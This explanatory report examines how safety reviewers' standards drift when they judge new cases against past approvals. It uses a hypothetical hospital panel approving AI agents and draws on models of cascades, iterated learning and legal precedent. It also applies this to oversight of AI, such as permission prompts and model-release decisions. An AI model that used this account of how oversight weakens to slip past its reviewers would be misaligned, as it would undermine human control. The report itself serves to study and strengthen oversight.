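# How oversight standards drift when reviewers learn from past approvals

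## What it means to learn from past approvals

People who decide whether something is safe or good enough to proceed seldom find out whether they decided well. Journal editors, ethics boards, device regulators and the people who supervise AI systems all face this problem to some degree, and they tend to cope by looking at what they approved before. This often works, but sometimes their standard drifts away from the risk or quality it is meant to reflect, without anyone having decided to change it.

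### A hospital panel and three requests

Suppose a hospital sets up a panel to decide which AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) may work on its wards. UMass Memorial Health, a US hospital group, has a similar panel, an AI governance committee that includes clinicians, IT staff, lawyers, risk managers, ethicists and health equity staff, as Christopher Cheney reported for the trade outlet HealthLeaders. In *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, Vaidya (2026) lists documentation, diagnostics and patient monitoring among the growing uses of such agents. The hospital panel and the requests that follow are hypothetical.

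The first request is for an agent that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The panel has never reviewed an agent before, so it works from scratch. Members compare several hundred drafts with notes that doctors wrote and consider how a wrong note could hurt someone. They decide to admit an agent only if they expect it to seriously harm no more than one patient in 20,000. This agent narrowly meets that limit. After six months and 500 patients, nobody has reported any harm.

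The second agent drafts notes and also orders routine blood tests. The panel can now compare it with the agent already on the wards. It doesn't look much riskier, so they approve it. After another quiet half-year, the panel reviews a third agent, which sorts the overnight alarms from patient monitors and picks which ones wake a doctor. The panel compares it with the second agent and approves it as well. Suppose the true rates of serious harm are one patient in 20,000 for the first agent, one in 6,000 for the second and one in 2,000 for the third. The limit in the minutes is still one in 20,000, and the panel would have rejected the third agent if it had come first and been examined as carefully as the note-taker.

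The panel in the story is a *reviewing body*, meaning a person, panel, agency or automated system that approves or rejects cases. A *ruling* is a decision to approve or reject a case. The *standard* is the level of risk or quality at which the body actually switches from approving to rejecting, even if the minutes state a different level. A *precedent* is an earlier ruling that serves as a reason or guide for a later one. *Ground truth* is whether a case really was safe, sound or good, as one could establish without relying on any ruling. In the story, it is the three harm rates, which the panel doesn't know. An *anchor* is a source of ground truth, or a fixed reference, that does not depend on the body's own rulings. The doctors' notes were an anchor, but the panel stopped using one after the first request. *Drift* is a lasting change in the standard that no change in evidence or goals justifies.

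A past approval can also serve as precedent without anyone citing it. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) describes agents multiplying across hospital departments while their permissions to use particular tools persist beyond the original use case. An old approval then covers a new activity that nobody has ruled on.

### Why a quiet record tells the panel so little

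The two half-years without serious harm are very weak evidence in the panel's favor. If an agent seriously harms a share *p* of patients, independently of one another, the chance of seeing no serious harm among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 500 patients, that chance is about 97.5% with an agent that meets the original limit, and still about 78% with the alarm-sorting agent, which is ten times as dangerous.

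That assumes someone notices every harm. If the hospital's records miss half of them, the chance of a half-year with no recorded harm rises to about 99% at the safe rate and 88% at the dangerous one. A panel that began by thinking the two rates equally likely should put the probability of the safe rate at about 53% after such a half-year.

Half is a realistic figure. In a 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' systems had any record of harm events that its own earlier review had found among Medicare patients. Surveys from 154 hospitals covered 266 harm events, of which 49% were absent from the hospitals' systems and another 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals may not report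 even the events they do record. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* identified 15 recorded events that the rules required hospitals to report to outside authorities, and the hospitals had reported five.

These figures concern hospital care in general, and harm from an AI agent could be easier or harder to spot. Either way, an incident log is also partly a record of staff's judgments about what counts as harm. In 46% of the missed events, staff had not considered what happened to be harm. If staff grow used to a certain kind of mishap and stop recording it, the log will show fewer incidents even as care gets worse. A panel that relies on the log will then be checking its own shifting standard against the staff's, which has also shifted.

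Harm can also arrive late and far from its cause. If a drafted note omits an allergy, a different clinic might prescribe the drug a year later. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a national US sample in which only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them, as of 2024. Approval of one task may also be a poor guide to the next. The same review describes a voice-based monitoring system that completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatments.

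Approving something can help cause the good results that seem to justify the approval. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981), a review of research on judgment, describes a hypothetical waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. They tip well, perhaps because of the service, and he becomes more confident in his judgment. Similarly, nurses might watch a newly approved agent closely and fix its mistakes without reporting them, and the panel would credit the agent with the nurses' work.

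For some tasks, no later fact will show whether a decision was right. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of judging whether language is toxic, where the answer varies with the community affected. A body reviewing such decisions can still anchor its standard, but only to a fixed reference such as written criteria.

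### The half of the record that stays blank

Everything so far concerns agents the panel approved. About the ones it rejected, it learns nothing.

| Ruling | The agent is truly safe | The agent is truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | Right. The panel sees an absence of harm. | Wrong. The panel sees it only if harm occurs, someone records it and someone traces it to the agent. |
| **Reject** | Wrong. The panel never sees it. | Right. The panel never sees it. |

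Reviewers who learn from past approvals face *selective outcomes*, meaning they see results for the cases they approved and never for those they rejected. Einhorn and Hogarth used the example of hiring, asking how an employer can assess the performance of applicants it turned down. In their formal model, people could become and stay confident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions, because the results they saw were good for other reasons, such as a strong pool of applicants.

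Reviewers who learn from past approvals see outcomes only for the cases that were approved. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. Medicine has an older, related problem called verification bias, which arises when doctors establish who has a disease only among the patients they chose to send for the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on it from 1983. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of selective labels from child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing and content moderation.

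A reviewing body can learn from its own files what would have happened had it been stricter, but not what would have happened had it been more lenient. This asymmetry matters for drift. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. Where the model was stricter than the human loan officers, he could check its decision against repayment data, because the officers had made the loan. Where the model would have lent and the officers had refused, there was no loan and so nothing to check.

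So drift towards strictness is possible, and in one respect it is harder to catch. If the panel rejects an agent after a scare at another hospital, then rejects the next one for resembling it, and so on, no accident will ever expose the mistake. Drift towards leniency eventually causes harm, though it may first lead to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, in which people come to see a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The two kinds of drift also harm different people. In D'Amour's example, a bad loan hurts the lender, who notices, while a wrongful refusal hurts mainly the applicant. Similarly, patients whom a rejected agent would have helped don't know they have reason to complain.

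A second reviewing body with different habits can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that another decision-maker might have approved a case that the first one refused, and the case would then have produced an outcome. If the hospital across town admitted the rejected agent, that hospital's records are worth asking for. This helps less if both hospitals follow the same precedents.

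### What precedent is good for

Precedent is still useful. Two companies that submit near-identical agents in different months ought to get the same answer, and a panel that ignores its past rulings can't promise them that. Following precedent also lets applicants predict what will pass, and it leaves the panel more time for hard cases because members don't have to argue about note-taking again. An old ruling may also contain careful work that no current member could repeat from memory, such as the comparison with doctors' notes.

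A more ambitious defence treats agreement among experts as evidence in its own right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes that a model should learn from experts' judgment where outcomes are missing because experts consistently refuse a certain kind of case, and from outcomes everywhere else. This is sensible if the experts agree because each has separately seen the same danger. If they agree because they all follow the same early ruling, their consistency adds no evidence beyond that ruling, and the two kinds of agreement look alike from the outside. Precedent keeps a reviewing body consistent, but whether its standards are right depends on whether the first rulings were sound and whether reviewers compare each later case with those rulings, not just with the case before.

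### Telling drift from its lookalikes

Suppose the panel approved 40% of requests in its first year and approves 70% in its third. The rise alone doesn't establish drift.

Apparent drift could be *noise*, where rulings on the same case differ but not in any lasting direction. For example, a committee might approve a file on Tuesday that it would have rejected on Thursday, when different members were present. Over a handful of requests, noise can look like a trend.

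Fatigue could also explain the change, if the panel has moved to longer meetings and approves whatever comes up in the fourth hour. Rulings would then vary with position in the session and recover after a rest. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell bad cases from good ones and how much evidence that person wants before acting. Fatigue tends to impair the ability to tell cases apart. A tired reviewer misses the flaw but would still object to it if someone pointed it out. This lowers the *detection rate*, the share of truly bad cases that a reviewer rejects. Fatigue and a changed standard can still be hard to tell apart, since EDPS notes that vigilance also declines over time when errors are rare, and that kind of decline need not end with the meeting.

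A panel is doing its job when it relaxes its limit for a good reason. A controlled trial might show that doctors catch nearly all the agents' errors, or the hospital might lose half its night staff, making it dangerous to go without an alarm-sorting agent.

Finally, the requests may have changed. If developers improve their products, or learn what the panel dislikes and stop submitting it, the approval rate rises even though the standard stays the same. An agent can also change after approval, even if the panel's standard does not. Engineers call this change in the agent "model drift" or "performance drift". *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) attributes it to shifts in data, workflows, tools and underlying models, and recommends continual monitoring.

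Comparing old and new rulings on the same files separates these explanations. Today's panel can decide twenty files from the panel's first year again, with the original rulings removed and the files mixed in with new requests.

- If the old files get their old answers, the standard has held and the requests have changed.
- If about as many flip from reject to approve as the other way, that is noise.
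- If the flips cluster late in the day, suspect fatigue.
- If files that once failed now pass, at all hours, and few go the other way, the standard has moved.

Even from the last result, we can't tell drift from a justified change without knowing why the standard moved and whether the reason came from outside the panel's own run of approvals. A trial reported in March is an outside reason, but two years of approving similar cases is at most about as much evidence as the quiet half-years were. The test is also weaker in practice because members may recognise an old file or mark it down for looking dated.

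Other comparators have narrower uses. A *frozen rater*, a judge whose scoring rule stays fixed, can score each year's new requests to show whether they are improving. A *seeded case*, a test case with a known right answer placed unannounced among the real ones, directly measures the detection rate. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes another comparator, used for Hyperscribe, a clinical agent that works inside electronic health records. Its developers test every candidate version against the full benchmark of scoring rubrics before deploying it, rather than accepting a version because it resembles the previous one. The rubrics provide a fixed standard as long as nobody rewrites them to suit the product, but they are not ground truth, because a version could score well on them and still harm patients.

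Rates of agreement are almost impossible to interpret without something to compare them with. The EDPS describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean the tool is good, or that the officers had stopped judging for themselves.

### Where AI oversight has this structure

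The hospital panel rules on whole agents, but the same pattern occurs on a smaller scale whenever an agent asks a person for permission to run a command, send a message or change a record. The person sees the results of the actions they allow, often only as a finished task, and never sees what a blocked action would have done. A high approval rate here is as ambiguous as the Spanish officers' 95%.

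The same problem arises when people label data for automated judges. They mark an AI system's outputs as acceptable or unacceptable, and developers train a second system to predict those labels. The second system learns the standard the labellers applied at the time, including any drift. Training on real outcomes instead doesn't fully solve the problem if outcomes are recorded only for cases that people selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that such a model estimates how likely an event is among people for whom a human has already predicted it, rather than for any given person.

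The same problem arises when a company decides whether to release a model. If the company asks whether the new model is much more dangerous than the one already on sale, it is repeating the question the panel asked about its second agent. The released model has months of mostly uneventful use behind it, and that record counts heavily in the comparison even though the harms at issue may be too rare or too slow to have appeared. A model the company holds back has no such record, so the people who argued against releasing it have no evidence from its use to cite in the next decision.

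## Mathematical models of standards built on earlier rulings

The hospital panel went wrong in small steps by comparing each agent with the one before it. Mathematical models help show how far such steps can move a standard and what slows the drift. The first model below is an illustration written for this report. The others come from research on language, economics and law, most of which was not about safety reviewers.

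### A standard that inherits its own errors

Let a panel's standard be a number, where zero is the level the true risks would justify and higher numbers are more lenient. Each new standard equals the last one plus a small push *b*, always in the same direction, and a random error of typical size *s*. The push might come from applicants who each ask for slightly more than the previous one got. The random error covers things like who attended and how well the applicant presented the case.

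After *t* rulings, a push of *b* per ruling adds up to a shift of *bt*. The random errors partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation grows more slowly, as *s*√*t*. With *b* = 0.2 and *s* = 1, the push in any single ruling is a fifth of the ordinary error, too small for reviewers to notice. After 100 rulings, the average shift is 20 and the standard deviation is 10.

An anchored panel compares its standard with ground truth at each ruling and corrects a share *k* of the gap. An error *e* then becomes (1 − *k*)*e* + *b*, plus the new random error. The average error stops growing once the correction *ke* equals the push *b*, so it settles at *b*/*k*. The spread settles at *s*/√(1 − (1 − *k*)²).

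| Rulings | No anchor: average shift | No anchor: spread | Anchor with *k* = 0.1: average shift | Anchor with *k* = 0.1: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Even a weak anchor makes a large difference, because the correction grows with the error while the push stays constant. But some error remains for as long as the push continues. Doubling *k* to 0.2, for example, lowers the average error to 1. If the anchor itself is off, the standard will be off by the same amount, on top of *b*/*k*. If a panel instead corrected itself completely after every tenth ruling and not in between, its average error would climb to 2 before each correction and then drop to zero. Over the whole cycle, the error would average about 1, half of what remains when the panel corrects a tenth of the error after every ruling.

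In the model, precedent also turns random errors into drift, even when the push is zero. If a panel judged every case afresh, each error would affect only that case. A panel that starts from its last standard carries every error into later rulings, so after 100 rulings its standard will typically be about 10 units from where it began.

*Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) proposes undirected copying as a null model for language change, meaning the explanation to rule out before attributing a change to any particular force. In the simplest version, a speaker remembers a fixed number of past uses of different forms with the same meaning. The speaker picks one memory at random, repeats that form, and overwrites another memory with it. No form has an advantage, yet all but one eventually disappear unless new variants keep entering. A panel whose files contain both approvals and refusals of similar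 requests could reach a uniform practice in the same way, and newcomers would probably mistake that practice for a policy.

A push can be distinguished from undirected wandering only when *bt* exceeds about twice *s*√*t*, which takes 100 rulings with these numbers. A panel that decided one case a month would need more than eight years. Deciding old files again would show much sooner that the standard had moved, though not why.

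A constant push is a simplification, because real pressure may fade once applicants get what they want, or reverse after an accident. The model also leaves out the source of the push.

### Chains of learners who learn only from each other

One possible source of drift is the reviewers' own expectations. Research on *iterated learning* studies what happens when people learn something from others who learned it the same way, as children learn a language from adults who learned it as children. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out what a long chain of such learners ends up learning if each one reasons ideally from what the previous one said.

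Their argument carries over if we replace languages with standards and sentences with rulings. Each reviewer reads the predecessor's rulings, infers the standard behind them and then makes new rulings, from which the next reviewer learns. Nobody investigates a case independently. Before reading anything, a reviewer gives each possible standard *h* a probability P(*h*), called the prior. P(*d*|*h*) is the probability that someone with standard *h* would produce the set of rulings *d*. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each standard once the reviewer has read the rulings:

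P(*h*|*d*) = P(*d*|*h*) P(*h*) / P(*d*)

Here P(*d*) is the overall probability of seeing those rulings, which is the sum of P(*d*|*h*) P(*h*) over all standards.

The proof assumes that all reviewers share the same prior, correctly understand how standards produce rulings, and learn only from the reviewer before them. It also assumes that each reviewer uses posterior sampling, which means adopting a standard at random in proportion to its posterior probability. For example, a reviewer who thinks there is a 70% chance that the predecessor was lenient has a 70% chance of adopting the lenient standard.

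Suppose that at some point in the chain, the probability that a reviewer holds standard *h* happens to equal the prior, P(*h*).

1. The next reviewer then sees the rulings *d* with probability P(*d*), by the definition of P(*d*).
2. Having seen *d*, that reviewer adopts some standard *h*′ with probability P(*d*|*h*′) P(*h*′) / P(*d*).
3. The probability that both things happen is the product of the two. P(*d*) cancels, leaving P(*d*|*h*′) P(*h*′).
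4. To get the total probability of adopting *h*′, add this up over every possible *d*. The terms P(*d*|*h*′) sum to 1, because a reviewer with standard *h*′ must produce some set of rulings. What remains is P(*h*′).

So the next reviewer's standard also follows the prior, and a chain that has reached the prior will stay there. The sequence of standards is a Markov chain, meaning that each standard depends only on the one before. By a general theorem about such chains, it approaches the prior from every starting point if reviewers can eventually move from any standard to any other and the chain doesn't cycle in a fixed rhythm. Each new reviewer brings the same prior, but the evidence behind the first rulings enters the chain only once.

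Griffiths and Kalish give an example with two languages, which we can read as a lenient and a strict standard that agree on half of all cases. Reviewers depart from their own standard by mistake 5% of the time. Each new reviewer learns from a single ruling by the previous one, and before seeing it gives the lenient standard a 60% probability. If the first reviewer is strict, the second is lenient with probability 36%, the third with probability 50% and the sixth with probability 59%. If the first reviewer is lenient, the probability that later reviewers are lenient falls towards the same 60%.

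A committee would more naturally adopt the most probable reading of the precedents than sample one, and this changes the result. In the same example, a successor to a strict reviewer is now lenient 52.5% of the time, because half the cases don't distinguish the two standards and the successor then follows the prior, which favours leniency. A successor to a lenient reviewer is strict only 2.5% of the time, when the one ruling they see is a mistake in a case that does distinguish the standards. In the long run, about 95% of reviewers are lenient, and this share is the same for any prior probability of leniency between 50% and 95%.

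*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, a review by Kirby (2017), describes the same amplification in a model of regular and irregular grammar. Learners who picked the most probable language made regular languages far more common than their prior implied. A barely detectable preference had as much effect as a strong one, and the effect was larger when each learner saw less data. Kirby adds that in most such models the prior influences the final outcome, but the outcome does not mirror the prior. In a reviewing body, a preference too slight to show up in any one member's rulings could therefore determine the standard, especially if new members learn from a handful of recent cases.

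Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another, including knowledge from other fields and limits of memory, so a prior need not be a prejudice. If reviewers arrive with sound expectations about what is dangerous, a chain that returns to those expectations does little harm. It does the most harm where the first reviewers discovered something surprising, because their successors will gradually lose that discovery. Chains depend on priors so strongly that psychologists use chains of people to measure what their participants expect. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied this method to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*.

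Real panels depart from the models' assumptions in ways that can limit drift. Members can read the whole archive instead of only the latest rulings, they come from different backgrounds, and they occasionally learn how a case turned out.

### How much evidence keeps a chain accurate

Giving each learner more examples slows the return to the prior, and Chazelle and Wang (2016) calculated how many more are needed in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*. In one of their models, learners estimate a number, and their beliefs about it follow a bell curve. Suppose each learner studies *m* examples from the predecessor and gives the prior as much weight as *r* examples. Each handover then preserves, on average, a share *m*/(*m* + *r*) of the remaining distance from the prior. With *m* = 90 and *r* = 10, 90% of the original distance remains after one handover but only 12% after twenty. This is the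 anchored model from earlier with *k* = 0.1, except that the anchor is what the reviewers already expected.

Training of fixed length therefore always fails eventually. Each handover loses roughly *r*/*m*, so the total loss stays small over an endless chain only if *m* grows slightly faster than the number of handovers. The hundredth reviewer would need more than a hundred times as many examples as the first, which no training programme could offer.

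Two changes make the task much easier. The first is to limit the possible standards to a finite list. The chance of mistaking one standard for another then falls exponentially with the number of examples, and Chazelle and Wang prove that logarithmic growth is enough, so each tenfold increase in the length of the chain adds a fixed number of examples. This favours written standards with a few distinct levels over a gradually shifting sense of what is acceptable. The second change is to let each learner pick a teacher at random from the whole past, including the original source. Even in the bell-curve model, the number of examples then needs to grow only slightly faster than logarithmically. A panel could imitate this by training new members on files from every year, whereas most panels would probably use recent ones.

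However, all of these extra examples come from earlier learners rather than from the world, so the method preserves the original standard whether or not it was right.

A chain of learners needs fresh evidence to improve on the original. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) models a chain in which learners estimate how often three outcomes occur. The true frequencies are 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner makes one true observation, updates the belief it inherited and passes the result on through a channel that carries a limited number of bits of information. If the channel were perfect, the last learner would know as much as someone who had made all the observations alone.

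With less than about 7 bits per handover, later generations did worse than the first. They inherited a confident belief centred on the wrong frequencies, and one observation was not enough to overturn it. After 20 generations, chains that passed on two or three bits did worse than chains that passed on nothing. Between roughly 7.5 and 10 bits, accuracy typically dipped, recovered and then levelled off. Above about 10 bits, learners kept improving almost as fast as with perfect communication. The thresholds are specific to this task, but Prystawski and colleagues found the same general pattern under other settings.

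They also proved a limit that holds more generally. Suppose the truth is one of *N* equally likely possibilities. Let *A* be the total information that learners pass along the chain, and let *B* be what the first learner knew about the truth plus everything new that the observations have revealed since. The chance that the chain ends up with the wrong answer is then at least

1 − (the smaller of *A* and *B* + 1 bit) / log₂ *N*

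With 1,024 possibilities, log₂ *N* is 10 bits. If the observations and initial knowledge together supply 4 bits, the chain will be wrong at least half the time, however carefully its members keep records.

For the hospital panel, *B* consists mostly of the original comparison with the doctors' notes. Two quiet half-years add very little to it, and better minutes would raise only *A*. In the model, though, one true observation per learner was enough for steady progress when the learners passed on their beliefs well. A reviewing body needs to learn the outcomes of some cases, though perhaps not all, and to record what it concluded from them in more detail than "approved", which conveys at most one bit.

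### Cascades, or why the tenth approval may add nothing

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who face the same decision one after another. Each has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not what they knew. An *informational cascade* begins when the earlier choices are such strong evidence that it makes sense for a person to follow them, whatever their own information suggests.

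In a simple model, hospitals decide in turn whether to adopt the same AI agent, which is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each runs a small trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The first hospital follows its trial. The second makes the same choice if its own trial supports it; otherwise the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin. If the first two hospitals make the same choice, the third should copy them whatever its own trial found, because both of their trials probably supported that choice and together outweigh its own. The fourth hospital knows that the third would have copied in any case, so it learns nothing from the third's decision and copies too.

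Suppose the agent is safe. The first two hospitals both reject it if both trials give the wrong result (9%), or if only the first trial does and the second hospital's coin toss lands on rejection (10.5%). The probability of a wrong cascade after two decisions is therefore 19.5%. By the same reasoning, the probability of a correct cascade is 59.5%. In the other 21% of cases, the two hospitals disagree, their decisions cancel out, and the third hospital is in the same position as the first. The eventual probability of a wrong cascade is therefore 19.5/79, or about 25%.

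A single hospital relying on its own trial would be wrong 30% of the time, and a long line of hospitals does barely better. If 25 of them had pooled their trial results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than 2% of the time. Each hospital makes the best choice for itself, without being careless or eager to conform, but in doing so hides its own evidence from the next. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), contrasts people who see only each other's actions with people who also see the private signals behind them. The second group eventually settles on the right choice. The review also mentions evidence that patients awaiting transplants turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue did so.

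In a cascade, unlike in the drift model, the first few decisions fix the standard, possibly in the wrong place, and everyone later adds to the apparent consensus without adding evidence. Cascades are therefore fragile. However many hospitals have joined, the cascade still rests on two early decisions, so public evidence weaker than a single hospital's trial can make the next hospital consult its own results rather than follow the others.

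A small amount of ground truth can therefore make a correct cascade much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that a correct cascade has formed by the thousandth person when private signals are right 75% of the time. It was 81% with no public information. With an average of one public signal per thousand people, each as reliable as a private one, it rose to 86%, and with ten it rose to 98%. These signals have to be independent and arrive whichever way the cascade has gone. Outcomes observed only for approved cases fail the second condition, because they can reveal a wrong approval but never a wrong rejection.

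The order of speaking also matters. If the best-informed person decides first, everyone else has reason to follow at once, and the group acts on one person's information. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that it may be better for the least informed to go first, so that those with better information can still break a mistaken cascade. A panel could therefore hear from its junior members before the chair.

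### Whether courts escape the problem

Courts are the most obvious place to look for cascades because judges are expected to follow earlier decisions. In *Stampede to Judgment*, Daughety and Reinganum (1999) modelled appeals courts that each have some private information about how a supreme court would interpret the law. Each court also sees other appeals courts' decisions in similar cases, which aren't binding but are evidence of the correct interpretation. As these decisions accumulate, courts give them more weight and their own information less, and may herd towards an interpretation that the supreme court would reject.

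The supreme court limits drift here, but it hears few cases. The US Supreme Court is more likely to hear a question when appeals courts disagree on it. If those courts herd by following each other's rulings, they no longer disagree, which removes one of the main reasons to check their decisions. Hospitals have the same problem if disagreement among reviewers is what prompts them to ask for an outside opinion.

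In *Precedential Cascades: An Appraisal*, also from 1999, Eric Talley doubted that the theory fits courts so well. Judges publish their reasons, so a later judge can learn what the earlier one knew and how strongly the evidence favored one side. Losing parties can also appeal, which brings in judges who are free to disagree. Both features weaken the assumption that later decision-makers see only earlier outcomes.

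How much this should reassure a reviewing body depends on what its written reasons contain. If the hospital panel had recorded "we compared 300 drafts with doctors' notes and found four dangerous omissions", a later panel could use that evidence and add to it. From a reason like "substantially similar to the agent approved in March", a later panel learns only the earlier ruling. A long file of such reasons can look like careful deliberation, but a cascade can still occur.

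Appeals work less well as a correction in safety review than in lawsuits. Either side can lose a lawsuit, and the loser has a reason to appeal. The applicant is usually the only party before a safety panel, and will appeal a refusal but never an approval. The patients whom a bad approval endangers may not know that the panel exists. Appeals would then correct only the decisions that are too strict. In the drift model, this is a positive value of *b*, so a procedure meant to correct errors could itself make standards more lenient.

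### Can biased reviewers still improve a standard?

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) give a more optimistic account of precedent in *The Evolution of Common Law*, which models judges who want to impose their own preferences. A judge who dislikes a precedent can, with some effort, *distinguish* it by leaving the old rule in place but holding that the new case differs in some material way. In their example, liability for dog bites might at first depend only on how aggressive the dog was, and a later judge might add the question of whether the victim provoked it. The later judge may do this to favour owners or victims, but the rule now includes a fact that it previously left out. Gennaioli and Shleifer found that the law improves on average, because it becomes more precise and because the biases of different judges tend to offset each other.

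Here is an invented example of this for a safety panel. Each agent has two scores from 0 to 1, one for how dangerous its mistakes are and one for how closely staff check its work, and all combinations are equally common. The right decision is to approve an agent whenever its checking score exceeds its danger score. The first panel considers only danger and approves every agent that scores below 0.5. A later panel keeps that dividing line but also considers checking. It approves agents on the safer side if their checking score is above 0.25, and agents on the more dangerous side if their checking score is above 0.75.

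| Rule | Share of rulings that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Danger only | 25% |
| Danger and checking | 12.5% |
| Danger and checking, with both new cut-offs too lenient by 0.2 | 20.5% |
| Danger and a fact that has no bearing on safety | 37.5% |

The biased panel in the third row still improves on the original rule, because the new fact helps more than the bias hurts. The panel in the last row distinguishes its precedents just as diligently, but it uses an irrelevant feature, such as how polished the application is, and makes the rule much worse.

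The optimistic result therefore depends on choosing facts that matter, which is easier for courts than for a panel that never sees outcomes. In a dog-bite case, the judge knows that harm occurred and hears two sides argue about what caused it. A safety panel usually rules before anything has happened, so it has to guess which differences between two agents will matter. Some differences are easy to judge. Ordering a blood test clearly differs from drafting a note that a doctor will read before signing, and the hospital panel could have distinguished its first approval on that ground without outcome data. It is much harder to know in advance whether a change in the underlying language model, for example, matters.

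Biases are also less likely to cancel out on a panel, because that requires members who lean in different directions. If members come from the same profession, work for the same hospital and feel the same pressure to adopt new tools, their biases will add up. The results on iterated learning are discouraging here, because a chain of reviewers amplifies the biases they share.

The model also requires reviewers to treat the old rule as a fixed boundary when they refine it. A panel can control this through how it words its approvals. Later members can narrow a rule such as "approved because a doctor reads every draft," but they have nothing stable to refine if the rule is "no riskier than the last one," because that boundary moves with every approval.

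### What a clean record proves

Reviewers who lack good evidence about individual cases often point to their overall record, saying that they have approved many things and nothing has gone wrong. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the risk could still be given such a record. If each case independently carries a risk *p* of harm, the chance of no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least one time in twenty. This value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

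After 24 trials without harm, the number of Space Shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, the risk per trial could still be as high as roughly 12%. Someone who began by considering every level of risk equally likely would estimate the chance of harm on the next trial at 1 in 26, or about 4%. But a body that promises to keep risk below a certain level has to care about the 12% upper limit.

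If the hospital panel sees no serious harm in 500 patients, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 170. To show with the same confidence that an agent meets the limit of 1 in 20,000, the panel would need to see no serious harm in about 60,000 patients. If the hospital's records miss half of all harm, it would need twice as many.

Each approved agent counts as only one trial of the panel's judgment, even if, like the first agent, it may have safely cared for thousands of patients. When the panel took up its third request, it had approved two agents. Two approvals without harm provide almost no evidence about whether the next approval will be sound.

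The rule of three also assumes that every approval carries the same risk, which is false when standards drift. Suppose the risk rises steadily over 24 approvals, starting near zero. If the average risk were about 11.5%, much as before, there would still be a one in twenty chance of a record with no harm. But the most recently approved product would have a risk of about 22%, and the next applicant will ask the panel to compare its own product with that one.

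## Laboratory experiments on judging without learning the outcome

Experiments can test whether people behave as the models assume, because researchers control the cases and decide what participants find out. In many of these experiments people's standards shifted, and whether they became stricter or more lenient depended largely on which cases people compared and what they learned after each judgment.

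### When bad cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment closest to the work of a reviewing body. In it, 84 Harvard students played the part of an ethics board, and each approved or rejected 240 short proposals for studies on human volunteers. One harmless proposal was to ask volunteers to list cities they would like to visit. An ambiguous one was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. About 360 online raters had already scored the proposals, and their average scores served as a fixed measure of how ethical each one was.

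At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. This share stayed the same for half of the students, but for the others it fell in steps after the 96th proposal, to about 4% over the last 72. Nobody told the students whether their rulings were right. Those with a steady mix treated ambiguous proposals the same way at the end as at the beginning, while those who saw fewer unethical proposals over time began to reject more of the ambiguous ones.

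The students had drifted towards strictness. Most ambiguous proposals have no correct answer, so we can't say the later rulings were worse than the earlier ones. But the rulings were inconsistent, because a proposal's chance of approval depended on which other proposals were in the queue.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with much simpler material. In one study, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. For about half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the color range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call purplish dots blue. In another, 48 students judged computer-generated faces, and those who saw threatening faces become rare began to see neutral ones as threatening. Conversely, in a study with 22 students, those who saw blue dots go from rare to common became less willing to call a borderline dot blue.

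One explanation is that people judge each case against others they have seen recently. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe one version, range-frequency theory, in which a judgment depends on where a case falls between the extremes and how it ranks among recent cases. After a run of harmless proposals, a slightly troubling one ranks near the worst. They cite later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also became more extreme, so that ambiguous cases kept their relative position.

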